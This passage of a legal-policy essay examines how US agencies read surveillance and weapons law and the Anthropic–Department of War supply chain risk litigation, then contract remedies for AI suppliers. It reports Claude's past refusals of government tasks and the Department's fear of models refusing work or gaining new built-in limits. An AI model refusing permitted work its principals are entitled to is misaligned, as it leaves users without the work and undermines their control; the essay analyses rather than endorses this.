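The ruling did not stop the program immediately, because the court let the denial of an injunction stand. Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, and Congress replaced it the next day with the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection. The government then asked the FISC to let the program run for a 180-day transition, and the ACLU reports that the FISC agreed. So collection under this reading of "relevant" lasted about nine and a half years, and bulk collection as a whole lasted about fourteen. The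 appeals court later wrote that Congress had "endorsed our understanding of the key term 'relevance'" (quoted in emptywheel's *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant*, 2015).

The agency could not simply do what it liked. Judges approved the program every ninety days, and the Board found no evidence of bad faith, though it also concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program. One of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion about a number before an analyst could search for it, and inspectors general and Justice Department attorneys audited the results. But those checks mostly concerned whether analysts followed the rules for searching the database. They did little to test whether the word "relevant" could justify building it, and for seven years nobody in a position to challenge that interpretation knew about it.

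### Location data bought from brokers

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Department, interpreted the law on location data without a court's involvement. Senator Ron Wyden had asked whether it bought location data from phone apps and how it read *Carpenter*, the 2018 decision that requires a warrant for persistent location records. In a memo dated January 15, 2021, DIA replied that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data for intelligence purposes, CyberScoop reported.

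Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021) reports that DIA paid another agency to buy the location data, which arrived unsorted by country. DIA then moved the points located in the United States into a separate database. Its analysts needed permission to search that database and had received it five times in two and a half years.

DIA's legal argument was respectable. The police in *Carpenter* had not bought the records, and the Supreme Court expressly did not address collection for foreign affairs or national security. Army Major Steven Szymanski, who has analyzed the memo, supports letting intelligence agencies keep buying such data under substantial oversight. But a court could well have decided that what the records reveal matters more than how the government got them. A person whose phone was in the database had almost no way to find out and ask a court to rule.

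The public learned of a related practice even more slowly. In a letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Wyden (2024) wrote that the Department had told him in March 2021 which of its components were buying Americans' data, including the NSA, which bought records of domestic internet use. The Department refused his May 2021 request to publish this unclassified information. It agreed only after he blocked the nomination of a new NSA director, nearly three years after first giving him the information.

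The law on such purchases has changed a little since 2021, mostly for the companies that sell the data. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against X-Mode Social, a broker whose location data had reached US military customers through contractors. According to Wyden, the FTC held that selling such data is unlawful unless people gave informed consent, including to sales for national security. He knew of no company that asked for that consent and concluded that the whole industry was probably breaking the law. This supports the argument that the agencies' purchases are improper, but a broker's breach of consumer law does not make the government's purchase an unlawful search.

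Attempts to bind the agencies themselves have achieved less. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The next month the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework that called for extra safeguards on sensitive purchased data but did not require a warrant.

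In early 2026 Astral Codex Ten, like Amodei, still described buying and analyzing most such data as legal. It made an exception for certain phone location data because of *Carpenter*, the same exception DIA had rejected five years earlier.

The phone records and location data cases show that an agency can act for years on a debatable reading of the law before outsiders can challenge it. They don't show how often this happens, because both became known through controversy, one after a leak and the other through an unusually persistent senator. When an agency lawyer tells an official that a plan is illegal and the official drops it, there is usually nothing to leak. DIA's five searches also show that an agency may claim a broad power and use it sparingly, although DIA set that limit itself and could presumably have relaxed it.

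### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

There is less law on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. The laws of war apply to every weapon, so aiming one at civilians is unlawful whether a person or a machine does it. But the main US rules specific to autonomous weapons are in the Department's own DoD Directive 3000.09. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

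The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. When the Department reissued it in 2023, an official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. It also does not define "appropriate", which the US government has called "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions within one system.

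Some flexibility makes sense because no single level of human control suits every weapon. A ship's missile defenses may have seconds to react, so requiring a sailor to approve each shot could get the ship sunk, while a drone searching a city for one man can usually wait for approval. But the Department decides what level is appropriate for a weapon that it also wants to use, and it is hard to think of a design that it would be forced to call inappropriate.

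The Department can also change the rule. The directive dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed in March that the January 2023 version was the latest. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still treated the update as pending in July. The 90 days ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the Department has issued a new version.

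The update could matter a great deal for language models. CSIS reads the directive as defining autonomous weapons by what a system does, but says people still apply the definition mainly to the drone or missile that does the damage. They can overlook software that chooses targets and assigns drones to them, even if that software makes the decision that matters. CSIS wants the definition to cover such software explicitly. Until it does, an official could say in good faith that a model choosing targets from a data center is not an autonomous weapon, since it has no warhead.

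Congress may limit the Department's discretion here. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress enacts this, the Department could no longer remove the requirement by rewriting a directive. The draft keeps the vague word "appropriate" but adds requirements that are easier to check, such as that operators be able to supervise and stop a system and that the system record how it selected its targets. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which leaves much less to interpret. The draft also urges the Department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

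### Is an arguably lawful use a breach?

*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, argues that a buyer limited to lawful purposes does not breach the contract by doing something "only arguably illegal". Courts have decided few national security cases, and fewer about new technology, so not much is definitely illegal. A government lawyer can nearly always find a supporting argument made by a respected scholar or an earlier administration.

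In one of the essay's examples, which is close to current practice, the Department uses AI to combine commercial databases with drone footage and build a profile of every undocumented immigrant in the country. The author is certain that doing this to citizens would violate the Fourth Amendment, but undocumented immigrants have weaker and less settled protection. In a more extreme example, the Department stations autonomous drones around the world with orders to attack a country's leader whenever they calculate that this would serve American interests. The author thinks this should be illegal but that the Department would have a legal argument for it. Probably nobody would have standing to challenge the plan before an attack, and even if someone did, a court might decline to rule on the president's war powers.

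As a statement of contract law, this goes too far. The clause says "lawful", so a court that reached the question would have to decide whether the use was lawful. If it was not, the buyer broke the contract, even if many professors agreed with its lawyers. Only self-judging wording, such as "which the Department considers lawful", would change that. The essay is more persuasive as a prediction, because a supplier that alleges a breach normally has to prove it, and proving that a secret program breaks a law that no court has yet interpreted may be close to impossible.

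Defenders of the clause can answer that the executive branch's interpretation of the law is subject to checks. Congress passed FISA in 1978 after investigating earlier abuses. The law made some unauthorized surveillance a crime, which gives officials a personal reason to be careful. Inspectors general audit programs, and members of Congress can demand documents or hold up nominations, as Wyden did. In the phone records case, a court rejected the government's reading and Congress then changed the law. These checks do constrain the government, and a private company could not reproduce most of them by writing its own limits into a contract.

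According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that critics can't distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts and also believe that Anthropic's contractual restrictions would have held. She is right about a government that acts in bad faith, since it could misread an explicit ban as easily as a statute. But the officials who ran the phone records program seem to have believed their reading, and wording constrains such people more. They could stretch "relevant to an authorized investigation" to cover the program, but would have had very little room to do that with a ban on collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

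Timing is the bigger problem for a supplier. Suppose a company had sold the NSA software in 2007 to search those phone records, under a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes". If the company had somehow learned what the agency was doing and objected, the agency could have produced a court order less than ninety days old. The company would have had no appeals court ruling on its side until May 2015, less than a month before Congress voted to end the program.

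## What have US courts decided about a supplier that would not accept "all lawful uses"?

A supplier that disputes the government's reading of a signed contract has to find out about the use and then prove a breach. Anthropic's dispute with the Department escalated at an earlier stage, when Anthropic refused to sign a term allowing "all lawful uses". Two federal courts have ruled on the Department's response. They agree that the Department may buy AI from another supplier, but on little else.

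### The negotiations

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Amodei gave mostly technical reasons for the two restrictions Anthropic kept. He did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he thought existing law was not written with AI's abilities in mind and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. He told Michael on January 15 that the proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail. He also offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

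Anthropic also had a moral reason, telling the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The Department could perhaps have addressed the technical worries through testing, but not the moral objection.

At the February 24 meeting, according to an account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and every other agency. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

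In his announcement the next day, Hegseth went further than a designation and told every company that does business with the military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing that the two sides were "very close here".

### "Veto" and "approval role"

Michael had set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. He wrote that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto". He also wrote that the risk had grown in stages as the company insisted on limits beyond the law, claimed an "approval role" in operational decisions, and took the argument to the press, and as its leadership questioned a use of Claude during a military operation.

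The memo gives no basis for the approval role. Michael later traced it to a discussion at a December 4 meeting about phoning Anthropic for exceptions.

"Veto" is a loose word for what Anthropic had, because Anthropic had no way to stop what the Department did with Claude Gov. The phone call would have been closer to a veto, since the Department would have needed Anthropic's approval before it acted. But the call was for exceptions to what the contract would otherwise have forbidden, so on paper the offer gave the Department more freedom.

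Michael could reply that an exception that depends on an executive answering the phone is not much help to an officer with minutes to decide. He could add that a military that honors its contracts has to treat a ban as a real limit on operations, even if nobody can enforce it. This second reply seems right, and Anthropic presumably hoped it was, because a restriction that the Department felt free to break would have protected nobody.

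### Two statutes

The Department had acted under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, so the company filed two suits on March 9. In one, it asked Lin to strike down the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the president's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's post. In the other, it challenged the exclusion made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, because that statute requires challenges to go directly to that court and no other.

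Both laws require the Secretary to determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. But the laws define supply chain risk differently, and the cases under them had different results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
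| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Ruling | Unlawful (one judge, August 27, 2026) | Lawful (2–1, September 25, 2026) |
| Free speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Due process claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress passed the law because it feared attacks on military systems through a global technology industry, and the Department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin took the statute to cover covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She reasoned that the limits on the Secretary's power would mean nothing if asking questions or bargaining stubbornly made a supplier a potential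 adversary.

By the time she ruled, the Department's lawyers had also stopped defending the main warning in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the customer has it, and the Department offered nothing to contradict this. The lawyers argued instead that any new model might contain flaws that are hard to detect because the models are opaque. But they conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, and the Department tests each version before using it.

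The remaining issue was whether the Department could trust Anthropic. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both restrictions in force. It had identified no supply chain risk before March 2.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that even "maximum deference" could not justify the designation because the Department could not state a reason for expecting sabotage. She also gave weight to the fact that, in little more than a week, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security and then declared it a danger, and Michael had written that a deal was close. By April the White House was discussing joint work on Anthropic's new model, Mythos. This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, since governments sometimes deal with suppliers they distrust, and a threat made while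 bargaining may not reflect anyone's considered view.

There were procedural failures too. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures would not work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any, and his six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion the law requires. The government's lawyers conceded that his order to military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic had no statutory basis. They had earlier described the formal designation as much narrower than the post. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, and even as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

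On the First Amendment, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the government's measures and, if so, whether the government could prove that it would have taken them anyway. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The government answered that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused the term without saying so publicly. Lin was not convinced, partly because the government had argued in its own filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the Department, a risk that would have remained even if Anthropic had signed.

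Lin might have used a more lenient test if the Department had only ended its contracts, because the government has more freedom to respond to its contractors' speech than to the general public's. She held that a ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies went far beyond a customer's decision to stop buying, and added that Anthropic would win under either test.

Anthropic won its due process claim because the government had publicly labeled it a security risk without first telling it why or letting it respond. It lost its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers. Gellis and Masnick, in *supply chain risk*, report that Judge Lin set aside the agency action and issued a permanent injunction. She did not question the Department's freedom to choose another supplier.

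### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk. He relied on Claude's past refusals and on the dispute about the overseas operation. He also described how Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a set of principles that Amodei says gives the model a character and values.

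This reasoning does not address the evidence that mattered most to Lin. Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery, but it has shaped the model beforehand and will shape the next one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at oral argument in May, Katsas suggested setting aside concerns about a real-time "kill switch", since the Department would still have an unpredictable model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

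But other companies' models are opaque too, and the best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. The majority's position makes more sense as a defense of the Department's prediction, because a company that insists on its own limits in a contract might well build similar ones into its next model. Sharon Swingle, who argued for the government, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The other suppliers had given the Department no comparable reason to expect new limits.

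The majority was also more willing to leave that prediction to the Secretary. On April 8, the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion during the case, in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtains AI during a war. In September, the D.C. Circuit majority treated balancing the risks of a new technology as the Secretary's responsibility. Section 4713 contains no self-judging clause, but this approach seems closer to good-faith review than Lin's. She wanted a reason that distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers of opaque models, while the majority found the refused contract term and the disputes around it sufficient.

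Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Department had kept buying from Anthropic even though the company had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Department acted only after he refused the term. Katsas read Hegseth's post, "for all its flourishes", as a complaint about that refusal.

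Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline. She noted that nobody at the Department had raised a supply chain risk until the argument reached the press, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement of February 26. That statement was both the refusal and the speech, so the dates cannot show which one prompted the exclusion, and it mattered a great deal who had the burden of proof. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, while Lin, having found that speech was a substantial motive, required the government to prove that it would have acted even without the speech. She was also reviewing broader measures, including the ban on private dealings, which is hard to explain as a response to a contract term.

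The majority rejected the due process claim because the Department had promptly notified Anthropic and then let it contest the decision. Section 4713 permits an agency to act first and give notice later in urgent national security cases. The Department reaffirmed the exclusion on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision, and the court denied both.

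Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reason reports that she found the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not decide the First Amendment question. Bloomberg Government reports that earlier, at the argument, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

There is a good textual argument for her result. The definition begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list, here "otherwise manipulate", in light of the items before it. A supplier that trains refusals into a model and tells customers about them is designing its product, and it would be odd to call that manipulating the design. But Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713 where section 3252 has "an adversary", which suggests it wanted the later law to reach further. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking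 for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the legislative history points to other kinds of threat.

### Control and reliability

If a company's terms forbid something that the law permits, its executives have in effect made a rule for the military. Americans cannot vote Amodei out for such a rule, as they can the president who commands the armed forces and the members of Congress who write the laws on war and surveillance. Commanders also need to know before an operation what a tool will do, which is hard if the model might refuse a task or the supplier's lawyers might reinterpret the contract partway through. The Department can make this argument without claiming that the two restrictions were unreasonable, because once it had built Claude into its systems, it would have had difficulty resisting a third.

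Anthropic answers that it knows better than any customer how its model fails. An engineer who calls an engine unfit for a certain helicopter is likewise not trying to command the air force. Such knowledge justifies a warning, but the Department could listen to the warning and take the risk anyway. To justify banning a use, Anthropic also needs to argue that a company may decline to sell its product for a purpose it objects to. That argument is strong when the buyer has alternatives, and Hegseth said on February 24 that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

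Both sides could be right, and the obvious outcome would then have been for the Department to buy from another supplier. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the Department had invoked a rarely used statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The Department told Lin that ordinary procurement would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This concern has some merit because Claude had reached the military largely through other companies' platforms. Lin replied that Michael had not raised it in his memo, and that procurement rules already appear to have ways to keep out a risky subcontractor.

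### The meaning of the restrictions

Neither court decided what "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare" means, or who may interpret such words in a signed contract. Nobody had sued for breach. Katsas treated the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation as a source of uncertainty, while Lin treated it as harmless, but neither had to interpret the restriction. Neither court held that a supplier must accept "all lawful uses". The courts also did not rule on the use of the Defense Production Act, because the Department never carried out its threat to use it.

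The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still affect who interprets a restriction in practice. If a disagreement about a term counts as evidence of a supply chain risk, a supplier that questions a use risks losing all its sales to the Department, including those through contractors. It may prefer to accept the Department's reading without objecting. The majority did not rely only on one executive's question, so the danger may be smaller than suppliers fear, but they still have reason to worry. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

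Lin's decision would protect a supplier that asks questions, but no other court has to follow a district judge's ruling. The D.C. Circuit hears every challenge under section 4713. As long as that court's decision stands, a Secretary who wants to exclude a difficult supplier has good reason to choose that statute.

### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The exclusion remains in force because the court never suspended it.

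The government appealed Lin's March 26 preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final ruling in August has since replaced the injunction, so the government would normally have to appeal that ruling instead. It is unclear whether it has done so.

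## What can a supplier do if the US government misreads the contract?

Anthropic went to court over how the government treated it after it refused a contract term. A supplier that has signed a use restriction can instead bring a case for breach if it later learns of a use it believes the restriction forbids. The kind of agreement it signed mostly determines who would hear the case and what the supplier could win.

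### When the government's decision was final

The US government once had almost complete power to decide its own contract disputes. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Wunderlich* (1951), which involved a standard-form contract to build a dam. The contract sent disputes over questions of fact to the contracting officer, the official who manages a contract for the government. The builders could appeal to the head of the department, in this case the Secretary of the Interior, whose decision would be "final and conclusive". They challenged several of the Secretary's decisions in the Court of Claims, which set one aside as arbitrary, capricious and grossly erroneous.

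The Supreme Court reversed, holding that only fraud could undo the decision. It defined fraud as "conscious wrongdoing, an intention to cheat or be dishonest", which nobody had alleged. The Court reasoned that the builders had signed the contract voluntarily, and that if the standard was too narrow, it was up to Congress to change it. This test was easier on the government than good-faith review, because even an absurd decision stood as long as the official sincerely believed it.

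Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the rule "makes a tyrant out of every contracting officer". Justice Jackson accepted that a contract may let one party decide disputes, but thought that party then had an implied duty to do justice. He would have let courts correct a mistake so gross that it implied bad faith, even if it came from carelessness or excessive loyalty to the department. He wrote that "men are more often bribed by their loyalties and ambitions than by money." His description fits the officials who stretched the word "relevant" to cover everyone's phone records much better than an accusation of fraud would.

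The clause in *Wunderlich* covered only questions of fact, such as how much earth a builder had moved. The meaning of a contract term is normally a question of law. But in *United States v. Moorman* (1950) the Court had already enforced a broader clause that made a department's decision final on whether the contract required certain work, even though the answer depended on how to read the specifications. A contract of that period could therefore have made the government's reading of a restriction almost impossible to challenge.

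Congress responded with the Wunderlich Act of May 1954. Its first section, printed in the U.S. Code (2009), stopped the government from using a contract clause to limit court review to fraud. An official's decision still stood unless it was fraudulent, capricious, arbitrary, so grossly wrong that it implied bad faith, or unsupported by substantial evidence. The second section banned clauses that made an official's decision final on a question of law, as the Supreme Court noted in *S&E Contractors v. United States* (1972).

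From then on, courts decided for themselves what a term meant but deferred to agencies on the facts. In *United States v. Carlo Bianchi & Co.* (1963), according to a Michigan Law Review case note, *Government Contracts*, the Supreme Court limited judges to the agency's record unless the contractor alleged fraud. To prove how an agency had used its product, a supplier would have had to rely on the record of the agency's own proceedings.

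The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 now governs most purchases. Under the U.S. Code's *Contract Disputes* (2017), a contractor may sue "notwithstanding any contract provision" to the contrary, and the court hears the case de novo, deciding both the facts and the law afresh. So an agency could not bring back the *Wunderlich* clause in these contracts. A table in the U.S. Code lists the Wunderlich Act as repealed in 2011, when Congress reorganized the procurement laws. According to the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* (2024), the repeal should not be taken as evidence of whether the Act had still been in effect.

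Although the judge hears the dispute afresh and does not defer to the contracting officer's decision, the judge must still apply any self-judging wording the parties agreed to.

### A dispute under the Contract Disputes Act

Suppose the agency in the location-data example bought its model directly from the developer under an ordinary procurement contract, and the developer finds out about the profiles. The developer starts by sending the contracting officer a written claim. The government's standard clause, *52.233-1 Disputes* (2014), lets a contractor seek "the adjustment or interpretation of contract terms", so the developer could ask what "mass surveillance of Americans" means without asking for money. If it wants more than $100,000, it must certify that the claim is made in good faith.

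A supplier has six years to file a claim. The Department of Energy's *RFO Part 33 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), which sets out the revised federal rules on disputes, starts that period when the relevant events "were known or should have been known". This helps a supplier that learns late of a secret use.

The contracting officer then takes legal advice and issues a written decision with reasons. On a certified claim over $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide or to name a date for the decision. If the officer does neither in time, the claim is legally treated as denied and the developer can challenge the denial. If the officer rejects the claim and the developer does not challenge the decision, it becomes final.

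To prevent that, the developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. Both consider the claim from scratch, and either side may then appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, according to the Justice Department's *The Contract Disputes Act*. Board appeals in disputes with the Defense Department go to the Armed Services Board, which is part of that department. Its members need five years' experience in public contract law, and the Secretary of Defense appoints them in the same way as administrative law judges.

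A restriction that only repeats existing law can give the supplier a claim it might not otherwise have. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue to protect other people's Fourth Amendment rights. But if the Department promised OpenAI that it would respect those rights, OpenAI could claim that a violation broke the contract.

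### Working while the dispute continues

The developer may have to keep the model running while it disputes the government's reading. The standard clause requires a contractor to continue work, and to comply with the contracting officer's decisions, until any claim "arising under" the contract is resolved. The Department of Energy text defines this as a claim that another contract clause can resolve, such as one that adjusts the price when the government changes its order. Few contracts have a clause that gives relief for a broken use restriction, so a claim that the government broke one would usually only "relate to" the contract. The developer could then arguably suspend service, though it would risk default if a judge later disagreed.

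Alternate I, a variant of the clause, closes that gap by extending the duty to claims "relating to" the contract. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 33*, in effect since February 1, 2026, requires Alternate I for aircraft, missile systems and related electronics, and whenever the contracting officer determines that continued performance is "vital to the national security". An officer buying a model for classified networks could easily make that determination, though the developer can see which version of the clause is in the contract before signing.

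This wording may change again. Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026) reports that the council responsible for the procurement regulations proposed permanent rules on June 23. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* lists disputes and termination among the subjects of those rules.

If the developer wins, it will probably get money. Tillipman describes enforcement under the Act as "primarily reactive, not preventive", and neither the boards nor the Court of Federal Claims would normally order an agency to stop using a product. The boards and the court can sometimes declare what a contract means. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), the Federal Circuit allowed a contractor to seek a ruling on whether it had to perform an option the Army had exercised, but left judges free to decline such requests when money would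 be an adequate remedy. An AI supplier has a decent argument that money would be inadequate, since it cares about future uses and lost hardly any money on past ones, where the agency paid for every prompt, including the forbidden ones.

### Good faith and termination

Every federal contract carries an implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which binds the government as well as the contractor. In *Metcalf Construction Co. v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit held that a contractor can prove a breach of this duty by showing that the government unreasonably interfered with its work or destroyed its reasonable expectations under the contract. The Navy had hired Metcalf to design and build housing at a Marine Corps base in Hawaii, and Metcalf complained that officials had been slow to deal with bad soil and had obstructed its work in other ways. The trial court rejected the good-faith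 claim largely because Metcalf had not shown that the Navy set out to take back benefits it had promised, a test the Federal Circuit found too narrow.

So it might be enough for an AI supplier to show that officials adopted a strained reading to get around a restriction. The supplier would not need to prove malice. But the court also held that the duty of good faith cannot change the terms the parties agreed to. If they agreed to "all lawful purposes", the supplier will struggle to show that a lawful use defeated its expectations, and it can't use good faith to obtain usage reports that the contract never promised.

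The government can also terminate a contract for convenience, which means ending it because it no longer wants the work, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. According to the Supreme Court in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the contractor ordinarily recovers its costs so far, reasonable expenses of winding up, and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. Courts will intervene if the government terminated in bad faith, but contractors rarely prove that. Termination should not erase a claim for an earlier breach, but a supplier that depends on the contract has to consider the risk of termination before it files one.

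Suppliers have no standard right to leave the contract, though some negotiate one. Even then, leaving may be difficult. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the military depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told it to stop using the model, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

### Bitmanagement: winning and getting very little

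The Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) shows how little a supplier may receive after proving that the military exceeded its license. Bitmanagement, a German company, made software that let Navy staff view bases and other facilities in three dimensions. In 2008 it supplied the Navy with 100 single-computer licenses through a reseller. In 2012 the parties switched to a floating license, which let the Navy install the program on any number of computers but allowed only 20 people to use it at once. A tracking program called Flexera was supposed to enforce that cap by blocking new users once 20 people had the software open.

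In 2013 the Navy began installing the software widely, and eventually more than 429,000 computers had access to it. Flexera failed to limit the number of users as intended. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016 for "not less than $596,308,103", according to The Register's *How's this for irony?* (2016). The claim was for copyright infringement because, as the Federal Circuit (2021) later put it, no express contract or license authorized the Navy's copying.

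The trial court ruled for the Navy, finding that the parties' dealings had created an implied license. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed, but held that using Flexera was a condition of the license. The Navy had not met that condition, so its copying was infringement.

Bitmanagement asked the trial court for between $85.9 million and $155.4 million in damages. The lower figure was $200 for each of 429,567 copies. The court instead based the award on what the parties would have agreed if they had negotiated in 2013. It found that the Navy would have bought 597 more single-computer licenses at $200 and 100 floating licenses at $350. It therefore awarded $154,400, or about 36 cents per computer, plus compensation for delay. The Federal Circuit affirmed the award in January 2025, eight and a half years after Bitmanagement sued.

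The court depended on the Navy's own records to measure its use of the software. The Navy had logs for only two of the three years, and had tracked the software only when it was used with one of the Navy's platforms. The trial judge filled in the missing year with the highest annual figure available, 224 users, and accepted testimony from government witnesses that they knew of no other demand. The Federal Circuit had told the Navy to prove its own usage, which should have helped Bitmanagement. But Bitmanagement kept arguing for payment per copy and offered no estimate of usage, so the court had only the Navy's evidence.

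The sum is a poor guide to other cases because Bitmanagement was in bad financial shape in 2013 and was selling only a few licenses a year, which weakened its position in the hypothetical negotiation. Wilson (2025), in *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*, sensibly concludes that software suppliers should negotiate carefully and make sure they can enforce the terms they get.

The method of calculating damages is more worrying for an AI developer than the amount. A copyright owner who sues the US government for infringement can recover only compensation, so the government in effect takes what the Federal Circuit called "a compulsory, non-exclusive license". The court bases compensation on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. Even if a developer would not sell its model for domestic surveillance at any price, a judge could set a price for that use.

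### General Dynamics: a dispute the courts would not decide

In 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, which later became part of Boeing, a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for its carriers. According to the opinion reprinted by FindLaw, the companies were almost two years late by December 1990, and the Navy's contracting officer terminated the contract for default the following month. The Navy then demanded back about $1.35 billion of the $2.68 billion it had paid.

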